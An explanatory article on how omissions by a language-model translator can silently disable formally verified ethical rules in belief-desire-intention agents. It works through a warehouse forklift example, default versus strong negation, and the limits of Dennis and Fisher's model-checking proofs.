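# When a language model leaves out the fact that a verified ethical rule needs

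## How a language model supplies facts to a verified ethical rule

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. Some AI agents use one to turn an ordinary-language description of a situation into short logical statements such as open(dock_door). A second program treats those statements as facts and applies fixed rules to them to choose an action. Some of the rules can be ethical, such as a rule that a machine must not lower a load onto a person, and engineers can prove mathematically that the second program never breaks them.

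This division of labour limits the proof. A rule about people applies only when the list of facts includes a person. If the language model, which acts as the translator, leaves the person out, the second program still behaves as the proof predicts, and the load comes down. The failure is partly one of logic and partly of judgement, because the translator has to select which details of a scene matter.

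### What a BDI agent is

In most of this work, the program that applies the rules is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a design based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. Its beliefs are the facts it currently holds about itself and its surroundings. Its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the goals it has committed to, along with the plans it is carrying out to achieve them. The agent "believes" a statement only in the sense that the statement is in its belief base, the stored set of facts that its rules consult. Agiollo and Omicini (2025) point out in their survey, *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, that these beliefs may be incomplete or inaccurate.

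A programmer usually writes the plans in advance. Each plan has a goal or event that triggers it, a condition on the belief base, and a list of steps. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives a toy example in which an agent has the goal of eating and believes that it has money and no food. It adopts the goal of going to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and adds to its belief base that it has eaten. The agent cannot use this plan if it lacks the belief that it has money, even if it does have money.

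Agiollo and Omicini describe the textbook version of the agent's loop. Sensors deliver percepts, the raw items of input. A belief revision function adds them to the belief base and checks that they do not contradict existing beliefs. The agent generates candidate goals from the updated beliefs, filters out those it cannot achieve, then commits to a plan and acts. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that the BDI framework has no explicit model of the perception that produces these percepts and assumes that events simply reach the agent.

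### Why the rules stay symbolic and the input does not

Designers keep the rule-following part small because small, discrete programs can be checked. A robot's motors and sensors deal in continuous quantities, but its high-level choices rarely depend on exact sensor values. Fisher and colleagues observe that the decision-maker typically gets a yes-or-no alert that some threshold has been passed. This limits the possible situations enough to use a model checker, a program that runs through every possible execution of another program and reports any that violates a stated property. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) adds that the checker for Gwendolen, a BDI programming language, works on the same code the robot will run and doesn't slow the robot, because the checking is done offline. The guarantee covers the agent's choices given its beliefs,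 and Fisher and colleagues leave the accuracy of those beliefs to a separate analysis.

Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, argue that agents built purely on language models contain no explicit beliefs or commitments for a verifier to check. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast older knowledge-based systems, which store a new fact and reason from it afterwards, with language models, which use a fact in the prompt for the current session without changing their parameters. An engineer can inspect a list of the agent's facts only if the list is stored outside the model.

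A language model is useful here because a plain BDI agent accepts messages only in its own formal language, which few people write and no camera produces. Earlier chatbots could translate for it, but they needed training examples for each domain. A large language model accepts almost any sentence without that preparation. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, who built such a front end in *Let Me Talk to You!* (2025), acknowledge that this generality gives somewhat less control than tuning a system to one domain would.

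### What people have built

Agiollo and Omicini found 98 papers that combine machine learning with BDI agents or similar agents. Fifty of them use a large language model, several to turn input from the environment into beliefs. Only seven papers deal with belief revision, and most of those convert sensor output into beliefs without handling conflicts.

ChatBDI, by Gatti and colleagues, is the clearest case of a translator. It attaches to existing agents written in Jason, a widely used BDI language, and first collects the statements in each agent's beliefs and plans. When a user types that there is a bid of 255 euros for the flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December, ChatBDI finds the collected statement closest in meaning and has a language model fill it in, giving bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255). The agent receives this as a "tell" message and adds it to its belief base, which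 may set off a plan. If no collected statement is close enough, ChatBDI displays a notice that the message was not understood.

Gatti and colleagues tested the translation on about 230 sentences from ten domains. The system found the right stored statement 82.9% of the time. The language models then produced exactly the right logical content in 25.2% of cases, and got both the content and the type of message right in 17.5%. These figures are a poor guide to how a frontier model would perform, because they are averages over small models running on a laptop, some failures were due to capital letters or quotation marks, and the best model reached 45% on content. The test also compared each sentence with one expected statement, so it doesn't measure what a model leaves out of a longer description.

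Other designs use the model elsewhere in the loop. According to Gatti and colleagues, a 2025 system by Frering, Steinbauer-Wagner and Holzinger connects GPT-4o to Jason but interprets only one movement command. NatBDI, a 2024 system by Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, keeps beliefs and plan conditions in ordinary language and uses a model to judge whether the beliefs support the conditions. In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (2026), Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson use a model for nearly the whole loop, starting with a "Perceive" phase that extracts beliefs and a goal from the user's message. Their agent answered between 9.4% and 13.2% of 53 general-assistant questions, a result they attribute mainly to web search and tool use. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) have a model write new plans for the agent. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and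 agency* (2025) uses a formal vocabulary of mental states to constrain what the model writes, and tests, among other things, whether the model can spot contradictions.

None of these joins a language-model translator to formally verified ethical rules. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) adds language-model calls to a traditional agent toolkit, and it cites a survey that found little work even on this more general combination. In January 2026 a student project outline, *Instructing BDI Agents with Natural Language* (2026), was still proposing to add natural-language beliefs and plans to an existing framework, with Gwendolen among the candidates. The parts seem to exist separately, so a constructed example is the easiest way to see how they would interact.

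### A pallet in aisle 4

A warehouse robot has to lower a pallet in aisle 4. It first receives a short written report of the scene, perhaps from a camera-captioning system. The report mentions paint tins, a humming charger, an open dock door, and a cleaner's cart with a dripping mop, but not the cleaner, who is kneeling behind the cart where the pallet will land.

The robot's ethical rule forbids lowering a load when person_near holds. Here person_near is a predicate, a named property in which a fact can be stated, and it is also the rule's trigger fact, the one that must be in the belief base for the rule to apply. In a notation close to that of Fisher and colleagues, the programmer has built the rule into the conditions of two plans:

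```
Goal(pallet_lowered) : Belief(at(aisle4)), not Belief(person_near)
    <- Action(lower_forks), +Belief(pallet_lowered)

Goal(pallet_lowered) : Belief(person_near)
    <- Action(sound_horn), Action(wait)
```

The first plan lowers the pallet if the robot is in the aisle and person_near is absent from the belief base. The second sounds a horn and waits. (Treating a missing statement as false in this way is default negation; a stricter design would use strong negation and demand an explicit statement that nobody is near.)

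The report arrives, and the translator turns it into four statements:

```
in(paint_tins, aisle4)
running(charger)
open(dock_door)
in(cart, aisle4)
```

All four are true. The belief revision function compares them with the robot's existing beliefs, including at(aisle4) from its own navigation system, finds no contradiction and adds them. A missing fact contradicts nothing, so this check cannot catch it. The goal pallet_lowered is active, so the agent looks for a plan whose condition the belief base satisfies. The second plan requires person_near, which is missing, so its condition fails. The first requires at(aisle4) and the absence of person_near, so its condition is met. The agent commits to the first plan, lowers the forks and records that it has lowered the pallet.

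A log of the run would show no violation of the rule. A model checker would also pass the program, because there is no execution in which the robot starts to lower the forks while person_near is in its belief base. The rule was correct but had no effect in exactly the kind of case its designers wrote it for.

### Where the fact can get lost

In that run, the report contained a hint of the cleaner, but the belief base contained no statement about the cleaner. Facts can also be lost at other points, and a fix at one point may not help at the others.

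1. Nobody senses or describes the person. The camera faces the racking, the cleaner is behind the cart, and the report contains no trace of either cleaner or mop. A translator that works only from the report cannot recover what the report never had. Where neural networks do the sensing, Agiollo and Omicini regard the step from their output to reliable beliefs as an open problem, since the networks can be unreliable or overconfident.

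2. The report describes the person and the translator drops her. The text includes "cleaner working beside the cart", and the output still lists tins, charger, door and cart. Some designs make this likely. ChatBDI's published algorithm picks the single stored statement nearest to each message, so a whole scene report sent as one message would apparently yield one belief at most. The user would get no warning either, because the "not understood" notice appears only when nothing matches.

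3. The report only implies the person. This is the warehouse case. A dripping mop means that somebody was using it minutes ago, which is good evidence of a cleaner nearby and falls short of proof, as she may have gone to refill a bucket. A translator with instructions to assert only what the text states will follow them and leave person_near out.

4. No predicate exists for it. Suppose the translator may use only names from a fixed list, and the list came from the stock-keeping system, with entries for goods, doors and equipment. Then it has no way to write down a person. ChatBDI partly avoids this by collecting the statements that appear in plan conditions, so person_near would be on its list. A wet floor would not be, unless some plan already mentioned one.

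5. The fact goes under a predicate that the rule does not consult. The translator writes human_present(aisle4), the rule checks person_near, and no match occurs unless someone has written a rule linking the two. An engineer skimming the belief base would probably see nothing amiss. Gatti and colleagues report this kind of error, a mismatch in the predicate's name, among their wrong outputs. In the worked example that Lawton and colleagues give, two different quantities (the distance to the Moon and a runner's speed) both come out under the name target_entity.

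6. The fact becomes true later and no update arrives. The aisle is empty when the camera takes its picture, the cleaner walks back in a minute afterwards, and the forks move on the old report. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that agents should watch volatile features continuously and stable ones less often, and add that working out which are which is hard in a complex environment. The reverse case is open as well: Gatti (2026), in *Raise BDI Agents, First Steps*, which describes agents in simulated 3D worlds, asks how an agent can notice that an object is no longer there.

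### Omission, false assertion, recall and precision

The error in aisle 4 is an omission, meaning the belief base is missing a fact that is true of the situation and that a rule needs. The translator also left out the drip from the mop, but that doesn't count as an omission because no rule needs that fact.

The opposite error is a false assertion, in which the translator adds something untrue to the belief base. Suppose the same report arrives on another night, when the cleaner has just left the building. The translator infers from the wet mop that she is still there and asserts person_near, so the robot sounds its horn and waits even though nobody is near.

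Two standard measures for evaluating classifiers distinguish these errors. Let T be the set of true facts about the scene that the agent's predicates can express, and let A be the set of facts the translator asserts.

recall = (number of facts in both A and T) / (number of facts in T)

precision = (number of facts in both A and T) / (number of facts in A)

On the first night, T has five members: the four asserted facts and person_near. Recall is 4/5 (80%) and precision is 4/4 (100%). On the second night, T has four members and A has five, so recall is 100% and precision is 80%. Writing human_present instead of person_near would leave precision at 100%, since somebody is present.

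Overall recall can hide the error that matters. If the robot had a richer vocabulary, so that 40 facts were true of the aisle, and the translator asserted all of them except person_near, recall would be 97.5%, but the robot would still lower the pallet onto the cleaner. The rule depends on recall for its trigger fact alone, which is the share of scenes with a person nearby in which the translator asserts person_near. Even that figure means little without precision, because a translator that asserted person_near for every report would score 100%, and the robot would never lower a pallet.

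## What the logic does with a missing fact and with a false one

The robot in aisle 4 lowered the pallet because its plan treated the missing person_near as false. Under ordinary mathematical logic, the translator's four statements would not have established whether a person was near. Under a stricter style of programming, the robot would have waited. Programmers often inherit the treatment of missing facts from the language they write in, and that treatment determines what happens when the translator leaves one out.

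### What an absent statement means

In classical first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematical proof, a conclusion holds only if it follows from the premises. Neither person_near nor its negation follows from four statements about tins, a charger, a door and a cart, so whether a person is near stays unknown until someone adds a premise that settles it. An engineer who builds a robot on this logic still has to decide what it does when a fact is unknown, because the robot must either lower its forks or leave them up.

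This literal reading is awkward for querying a database. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) illustrates the problem with a small school that has four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C) and four stored facts: a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If asked who does not teach B, most people would answer c and d. First-order logic returns nobody, because no stored fact rules out c or d as B's teacher. Getting the expected answer to every question of this kind would require storing a negative fact for each of the other eight teacher-student pairs.

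Reiter's remedy is the closed-world assumption, which treats a basic positive statement as false if it does not follow from the database. Let DB be the stored statements, and let N contain ¬P(c) for every P(c) that does not follow from DB. A closed-world answer is whatever follows from DB and N together. In Reiter's example, an airline database has no entry linking Air Canada flight 103 to Vancouver and Toulouse, so he concludes that the flight does not connect them.

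Reiter acknowledged that the convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain", so someone who did not know whether a teaches C could not use it. He thought most applications met that condition. An airline does, because it writes its own schedule. In *Arguing from Ignorance*, Cummings (2020) gives a similar example, in which people reasonably conclude that a train does not stop in York because the timetable does not list York. She also notes that health officials once relied heavily on the statement that there was no evidence that beef was unsafe. An argument of this kind is only as strong as the search behind it. Nobody compiled the warehouse report as a full register of who was in the aisle, so the absence of people from the report is much weaker evidence than the absence of York from a timetable.

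*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978), which appeared in the same book as the published version of Reiter's paper, supplied the working procedure. A program may infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. In the warehouse, the program looks for person_near in the belief base, finds neither the fact nor a rule that would derive it, and proceeds as if the negation held. Clark justified this through the completed database, in which the stored clauses about a relation count as its full definition. If open(dock_door) is the only clause about open things, then a thing is open there if and only if it is the dock door. Because person_near has no clauses, it is false in the completed database. The omission has the same effect as a statement that nobody is near, although neither the report nor the translator made one.

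Reiter also proved that if a database holds only plain positive facts and simple if-then rules with positive conclusions, the closed-world negations can never contradict it. Deleting any fact from such a database leaves it consistent, so the robot's belief revision check could not detect the missing cleaner. Reiter further showed that adding explicit negative statements to a consistent database of this kind changes no closed-world answer. A robot that reasons this way therefore acts the same whether the translator looked for people and found none or never considered people.

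### Strong negation and the railway crossing

In 1991 the logicians Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz proposed giving logic programs a second kind of negation. They use "not p" to mean that p "is not known to be true", and ¬p to mean that p is false (quoted in Lierler, 2024, *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*). The first is called default negation and the second strong negation. A program with both can give three answers about a statement A: yes if its conclusions include A, no if they include ¬A, and unknown if they include neither.

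Lierler explains the difference by the situations an agent's beliefs leave open. On the older reading, a list of facts describes exactly one situation, in which everything not on the list is false. On the 1991 reading, the same list fits many situations. The robot's list fits both a situation with a cleaner in aisle 4 and one without.

The usual illustration is a railway crossing. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner, in *Answer Set Programming*, credit it to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. An agent has the task of crossing the rails if no train approaches, and a programmer can write this in two ways (the minus sign is strong negation):

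```
walk <- at(A,L), crossing(L), not train_approaches(L)
walk <- at(A,L), crossing(L), -train_approaches(L)
```

When an agent at a crossing has no information about trains, it walks under the first rule, but under the second it walks only if it can prove that no train is coming. An advantage of the first rule is that its conclusion changes with new information, so the agent stays put once train_approaches is added. But a train may be coming that the agent has not perceived, so Eiter and colleagues prefer the second rule for a critical case like this.

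Two sets of safety instructions for bus drivers follow the second form, and neither lets a driver treat a silent signal as proof that the track is clear. The rail-safety organisation Operation Lifesaver (2025) tells school-bus drivers not to cross unless they can see far enough down the track to be sure that no train is coming. They must look and listen even where warning signals are working and show nothing. The Georgia Department of Driver Services' *10.4 Railroad-highway Crossings* requires bus drivers to "know for certain that no trains are approaching" and asks for special care at crossings that have no signals or other traffic control.

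A programmer doesn't have to choose one negation for the whole program. Gelfond and Lifschitz pointed out that the closed-world assumption for a single predicate p is itself a rule:

```
-p <- not p
```

The rule makes p false whenever the program has no evidence for it. A programmer can include the rule for some predicates and leave it out for others, which gives the agent a closed world in some respects and an open one in others. A warehouse could reasonably close the predicate for stored goods, since the stock system logs every item that moves. No similar system logs people kneeling behind carts, so person_near should stay open.

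Suppose the translator records the evidence of the dripping mop as "the cleaner is in aisle 4 or in the break room". Reiter showed that the closed-world assumption leads to a contradiction with a statement of this form. The database proves neither half, so both are assumed false, which contradicts the statement. Answer set programming, the style of logic programming that grew from Gelfond and Lifschitz's work, avoids the contradiction by producing two answer sets (possible sets of beliefs), one for each location.

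Eiter and colleagues describe two ways of drawing conclusions from such a pair. Brave reasoning accepts a conclusion that holds in at least one answer set, and cautious reasoning accepts only what holds in all of them. Given a rule that a cleaner in aisle 4 counts as person_near, brave reasoning would permit the lift and cautious reasoning would not. A BDI agent like the one in aisle 4 has a single belief base and cannot record an either/or in it unless its designers add a predicate such as person_possible and a rule that uses it.

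### Three ways to write the warehouse rule

A designer could write the rule about people and pallets in at least three ways:

```
Presence ban:        forbidden(lower) <- person_near
Default permission:  permitted(lower) <- at(aisle4), not person_near
Proof of absence:    permitted(lower) <- at(aisle4), clear(aisle4)
```

The presence ban is incomplete because it doesn't cover the case where person_near is missing. Most agents would then go ahead, because they treat anything no rule forbids as allowed. This is default negation applied to "forbidden", and it makes the first two forms behave alike. The proof-of-absence form depends on a different trigger fact, clear(aisle4), which the translator has to supply. The table shows how each kind of mistake affects each form.

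| Form of the rule | Omission | False assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Presence ban | Translator drops person_near. The ban is idle and the pallet comes down on the cleaner. | Translator asserts person_near in an empty aisle. The robot waits for nobody. |
| Default permission | Translator drops person_near. The permission goes through and the pallet comes down on the cleaner. | Translator asserts person_near in an empty aisle. The robot waits for nobody. |
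| Proof of absence | Translator drops clear(aisle4) for an empty aisle. The robot waits for nobody. | Translator asserts clear(aisle4) with the cleaner there. The pallet comes down on her. |

Under the third form, leaving out the cleaner does no harm by itself, but falsely asserting that the aisle is clear does the same harm that leaving her out did before.

The stricter rule is worth having only if the translator has positive grounds for asserting "clear", such as a sentence stating that somebody walked the aisle and found it empty. Suppose instead that its instructions tell it to assert clear(aisle4) when the report mentions no people. The report on aisle 4 mentioned none, so the translator asserts it and the pallet comes down. The closed-world assumption has moved from the symbolic rules, where a reader of the code could see it, into the language model.

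If the programmer writes the third condition as `-person_near`, the logic treats it as the opposite of `person_near`. If the programmer instead uses a separate predicate called `clear`, the belief base can contain both `clear` and `person_near` unless someone adds a constraint forbidding the pair.

### When a missing fact makes the agent too strict

Whether an omission is dangerous depends on the fact's role in the rule, although the table might suggest that omissions are dangerous under ordinary rules and harmless under strict ones.

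A records assistant might be allowed to send a patient's file to her sister only if consent_given is in the belief base. If the translator skips the line of a letter in which the patient agrees, the assistant refuses the sister's request, and someone corrects the mistake later. If the translator asserts a consent that the patient never gave, the assistant sends the file, which is the worse error because nobody can call it back.

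A hospital delivery robot might have permission to cross a cordoned corridor only when the fact "emergency" holds. If the language model omits that fact during an emergency, the robot takes the long way round. This extra strictness can be dangerous, since the robot may be carrying blood for someone who is bleeding. If the model supplies that fact when there is no emergency, the robot crosses the cordon and endangers whatever it protects.

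A duty to rescue works the other way. Suppose a patrol robot must call for help when person_in_danger holds. If the translator leaves the fact out, the rule does not trigger and the robot does not call. If the translator adds the fact when no one is in danger, the robot calls and a first-aid team makes an unnecessary trip.

Facts that permit a risky action, such as `consent_given` or `clear`, are most harmful when the translator invents them. Facts that restrain a risky action or trigger a protective one, such as `person_near` or `person_in_danger`, are most harmful when the translator omits them. A single fact can have both roles. If another rule requires the delivery robot to make way for stretchers during an emergency, omitting `emergency` also fails to trigger that duty.

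Rescue duties are also hard to rewrite in the strict way that works for the pallet. Waiting is a tolerable fallback for a forklift, but in a rescue, doing nothing is the harm to be avoided. If the rule demanded proof of absence, the robot would call for help unless it could prove that everyone was safe. As an invented example, suppose that two patrols in 1,000 pass someone in danger and that the translator fails to assert "everyone safe" on 10% of the other 998. The robot would then make about 100 needless calls to be sure of making the two that are needed.

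### A thousand lifts

To illustrate the trade-off for the pallet, again with invented numbers, suppose the robot makes 1,000 lifts, with one person under the load in 20 of them and an empty aisle in the other 980.

Suppose the default is permission, and the translator misses 5% of the people who are there and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty aisles. With 20 people and 980 empty aisles, it leaves 0.05 × 20 = 1 person unprotected and causes 0.01 × 980 = 9.8 needless stops.

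Suppose the rule requires proof of absence, and the translator falsely asserts "clear" in 0.5% of occupied aisles and fails to assert it in 10% of empty ones. In 1,000 lifts, 20 of them in occupied aisles, a person is left unprotected 0.005 × 20 = 0.1 times, or once in every 10,000 lifts. The same 1,000 lifts include 0.10 × 980 = 98 needless stops.

| Per 1,000 lifts (invented rates) | Default permission | Proof of absence |
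|---|---|---|
| People unprotected | 1 | 0.1 |
| Needless stops | 9.8 | 98 |
| Lifts that go ahead | 971.2 | 882.1 |
| Chance that a lift going ahead has a person under it | about 1 in 970 | about 1 in 8,800 |

The stricter rule protects 0.9 more people and causes 88.2 more stops, or 98 extra stops for each extra person protected. If each stop wastes five minutes, that is about eight hours of forklift time, which most people would accept. A warehouse manager might still object that staff who sit through 98 false stops in every 1,000 lifts will look for a way to override the robot, and these numbers don't measure that risk.

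Requiring proof of absence causes far fewer extra stops per additional person protected when people are present more often. If somebody is present in 200 of the 1,000 lifts and the error rates stay the same, the default form leaves 10 people unprotected and causes 8 needless stops. Requiring proof of absence leaves 1 unprotected and causes 80, which is 8 extra stops for each additional person protected.

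The advantage of requiring proof of absence depends on false "clear" statements being rarer than missed people. If the translator asserts "clear" in 5% of occupied aisles, requiring proof leaves 1 person unprotected, the same as the default form, and still causes 98 needless stops. A translator that infers "clear" whenever a report doesn't mention anyone would probably do about as badly, because it would make mistakes on mostly the same reports. The real rates for any given model have to be measured by experiment.

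The last row of the table also shows how much evidence the translator's silence provides. Before any report arrives, the chance of a person under the load is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. When the translator doesn't assert that a person is there, the chance drops to about 0.1%. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* explains that if seeing a sign would make a hypothesis more likely, failing to see it must make the hypothesis less likely. The size of the drop depends on how reliably the sign appears when the hypothesis is true. If the translator missed half the people, its silence would only lower the chance from 2% to about 1%. Default negation treats the person as absent in both cases, because a yes-or-no condition on the belief base can't represent a probability.

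### What each error leaves behind

A false assertion puts an entry in the belief base. On the night when the translator asserted person_near after the cleaner had left the building, an engineer could find that entry in the log and compare it with the record from the staff door. If the system also stores the sentence behind each fact, the engineer could see that the model had inferred a person from a wet mop. The robot's behaviour is also a clue, since people tend to notice a machine sounding its horn at an empty aisle.

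An omission leaves no entry to check, so the log looks like that of any ordinary night.

The same asymmetry affects how much work an audit takes. A person can check what the translator asserted by comparing each entry in the belief base with the report, which for aisle 4 means four comparisons. Checking what it left out requires an independent account of the scene. Suppose the robot's vocabulary has 40 statements, four of which are in the belief base. Thirty-five of the other 36 are absent because they are untrue, and one is absent because the translator missed the cleaner. Nothing in the belief base distinguishes that one from the rest.

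Strong negation helps the logic distinguish a fact recorded as false from one that is missing. If the designers close most predicates, so that a missing entry counts as false, and leave a few open, the open predicates with no entry form a short list of unknowns. A supervisor can read the list, or the robot can act on it by requesting a second camera view. The designers can also expose omissions by asking the model about each open predicate in turn and recording its answers.

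Explicit negative entries also make contradictions possible. In *Negation As Refutation*, Fitting points out that negation as failure is always consistent because a query can succeed or fail but not both. When a system can refute a statement rather than only fail to prove it, the same statement may be both provable and refutable, and Fitting adds a truth value, "overdefined", for that case. This is useful to a safety engineer because the contradiction shows that at least one camera's report is wrong when one yields -person_near and another yields person_near.

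The system then needs a policy for clashes. Eiter and colleagues show that a program that derives both a statement and its strong negation has no answer sets, so it loses all its usable conclusions, even those unrelated to the clash. Stopping is the obvious policy for a forklift, but it would be a poor one for a machine that is keeping somebody alive.

A clash also requires two sources that differ. If both cameras face the racking, neither report mentions the cleaner, and a translator that treats silence as "clear" will produce two matching false statements. Unlike the omission, the false "clear" leaves an entry that investigators can trace, but they can do so only after the pallet has come down.

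### Why an agent cannot do without defaults

Default negation is risky, but ethical rules can't do without it, because no agent could prove every absence. Before lowering a pallet, the robot would have to establish that aisle 4 contains no cleaner, no gas leak, no child playing behind the cart, and so on without end. Reiter observed that negative facts generally far outnumber positive ones, and that storing them all is feasible only for toy examples. Much ordinary knowledge also takes the form of defaults, such as Eiter and colleagues' rule that a bird flies unless the program can show that it doesn't.

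Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, argue for using defaults in ethics. People assume that a bird can fly until they learn that it is a penguin, and Berreby and colleagues think moral judgement works in much the same way. How bad a theft was depends on facts such as whether the thief had other options, what indirect consequences followed, and whether there were extenuating circumstances. A judge who needed proof that no extenuating circumstance existed would never reach a verdict on any theft. It seems more sensible to judge on the facts available and revise the judgement when new ones emerge.

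Their own program shows the drawback of that approach. It applies the doctrine of double effect, an ethical principle for actions with both good and bad results, to the trolley problem. In the switch version, a train is heading for five workmen, and an agent can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person. One condition of the doctrine is that the good effect must be at least equivalent to the bad one. The program starts with a list of facts about who stands where. It also has a closed-world axiom, which treats a property as false unless some statement makes it hold.

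If the numbers are reversed, with one workman on the main track and five people on the side track, diverting the train fails the condition because it kills five to save one. But if the single line placing the five on the side track is left out, the axiom implies that they are not there. The program then finds no bad effect to weigh against the good one, so the doctrine permits diverting the train. Berreby and colleagues designed the system to derive its moral verdicts from facts about the world, without a programmer writing the verdicts in. Here it correctly derives a verdict from the facts it was given, but those facts omit the five people.

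The workable designs therefore mix the two negations. They use defaults for most predicates and require proof of absence for the few where a wrong guess could kill someone, waiting does little harm, and nobody keeps a complete record. In the warehouse, person_near meets all three conditions and the location of the paint tins meets none. Someone must still have thought of the hazard in advance. If the robot's vocabulary has no predicate for a gas leak, no rule can require proof that there isn't one, and the robot is free to carry on under either kind of negation.

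## What the published proofs of ethical behaviour guarantee

Once a designer has decided how a rule should treat a missing fact, the next step is to prove that the agent follows the rule. Between 2013 and 2024, the computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, with various co-authors, published a series of such proofs for ethical rules. Almost all of their theorems are about what an agent does given what it believes.

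### How a model checker examines an agent

The group's model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the agent's program and controls all its external input. The procedure has four steps.

1. The engineer lists the facts that the agent's rules use and that come from outside the program.
2. The checker supplies one combination of those facts and runs the agent until it finishes or reaches a state already examined.
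3. Along the way, the checker tests whether the required property holds.
4. The checker goes back to the last point at which the agent received information, supplies a different combination and runs the agent again. It stops when no combinations remain.

*Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) illustrates the method with an agent whose rules are to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and to follow a path if it believes there is one. The obstacle and the path can each be present or absent, and the checker tries all four combinations. It can then confirm that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle.

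### A robot, a hole and two humans

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt an earlier robot experiment as a program small enough to check. The world is a 5x5 grid with a hole in the centre. A robot and two humans start in a column along one side, and at each step each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot tries to reach a goal square, but it can also save a human by blocking their path. Before each move, a component called a consequence engine simulates the robot's options and discards those that are worse for the humans. The robot then picks the remaining option that brings it closest to its goal.

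Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fall, because sometimes one does: the robot travels in straight lines, and the hole can lie between it and the human. They therefore proved something conditional. They changed the simulated environment so that it asserted one fact whenever a human was in danger and another whenever the robot had a safe path to a human. The property for human 1 is printed as:

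```
□(B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □¬B(r, h1(hole))
```

The box means "always", and B(r, p) means that robot r believes p. The formula seems intended to mean that if the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it has a path to her, it never comes to believe that she has fallen in. The same property was proved for human 2.

The team exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities, and found that human 1 never falls and human 2 falls with probability 0.71875. Both properties hold even though human 2 often falls. The robot always moves first to the far corner, so when both humans approach the hole together, the hole separates the robot from human 2 and no safe path exists. On the intended reading of the properties, the robot must never have had both beliefs about human 2 in any run where she falls.

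The formula contains no term for whether human 1 is actually in danger. This makes no difference on the grid, because the program that moves the humans also asserts "danger" whenever it is true, so the robot's information about danger is always complete and correct. In her slides, Dennis paraphrases the conclusion as "the human doesn't fall in the hole", which drops the reference to belief. The paraphrase is fair for this grid but would not be for a robot that relied on a translator.

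Suppose a fault hides human 1 from the robot. The added facts about danger and paths were there only for the checker to inspect and did not affect the robot's choices, so losing danger(h1) alone would not stop a rescue. If the fault also removed the human from the simulation, every option would look equally safe for her, and the robot would head for its goal while she walked into the hole. The theorem would still hold, because the robot never believed that she was in danger.

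Even with perfect reporting, results from the grid do not carry over to physical robots. The original experiment used small wheeled robots in all three roles. The rescuer saved at least one of the two "humans" in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can cross the whole space in one step.

They also verified the consequence engine without the grid. A test environment offered it four abstract actions and assigned each one any combination of four outcomes: human in hole, robot in hole, human in collision, robot in collision. That makes 16 yes-or-no choices, or 65,536 combinations. They proved that if the engine selects an action predicted to end with a human in the hole, every other action is also predicted to end that way. The combinations include predictions that omit the human, and the engine handles those as designed.

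### An aircraft that has to land

A missing fact matters more directly in the group's work on uncrewed aircraft. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes Ethan, an extension of the agent language Gwendolen. An Ethan agent follows its ordinary plans until none applies. It then gets new ones from an external planner, which labels each with the ethical concerns it would violate. The agent ranks the concerns by seriousness and chooses the plan whose worst violation is least serious, breaking ties by the number of violations.

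One of their test cases has an intruder aircraft on a collision course. The concern φ4 is colliding with another aircraft, the most serious of four, and the theorem about it is:

```
□(B concern(φ4) → B others_violate([φ4]))
```

If the agent believes its chosen plan violates φ4, it believes every other untried plan violates it too. Similar theorems hold for the three lesser concerns. Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

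*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) developed the approach further. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) retells the 2016 paper's emergency-landing example. The aircraft has up to four places to land and follows four principles, in descending order of importance: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage itself, and do not damage property. The last column below adds an omission that isn't in the published example.

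| Landing plan | Principle violated, as labelled | Label if the planner misses the people |
|---|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Property | Property |
| Field with people in it | People | None |
| Empty public road | Property | Property |
| Empty field | None | None |

With the correct labels, the aircraft lands in the empty field if it can, and in the field with people only as a last resort. The checker varied which plans were available and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

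If the label omits the people, the ranking cannot distinguish the two fields, so the aircraft may land in either. If the empty field is out of reach, the outcome is worse, because landing in the occupied field is then the only plan without a recorded violation, and the aircraft must choose it over the road. The proof still holds. The aircraft has not landed on the road, so it satisfies the property about roads, and no concern is recorded about its chosen plan, so a theorem like φ4 does not constrain it.

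The opposite mistake is less serious. If the planner wrongly reports people in the empty field, the aircraft lands on the road and may damage property unnecessarily. The planner can also leave out a plan. If it never offers the empty field, the agent picks the road from the plans it has, which is again consistent with the theorems.

Dennis's slides list three ways the team varied the inputs for these checks. In the first, the plans and their consequences were fixed and the checker varied which plans were available. In the second, it varied whether the plans succeeded. In both, a plan to land among people would always carry the right label, because the engineers had written the label in. In the third, the plans were anonymous and the checker tried every combination of violated concerns. This search includes plans with blank labels, but an anonymous plan doesn't refer to a real field, so its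 label cannot be wrong.

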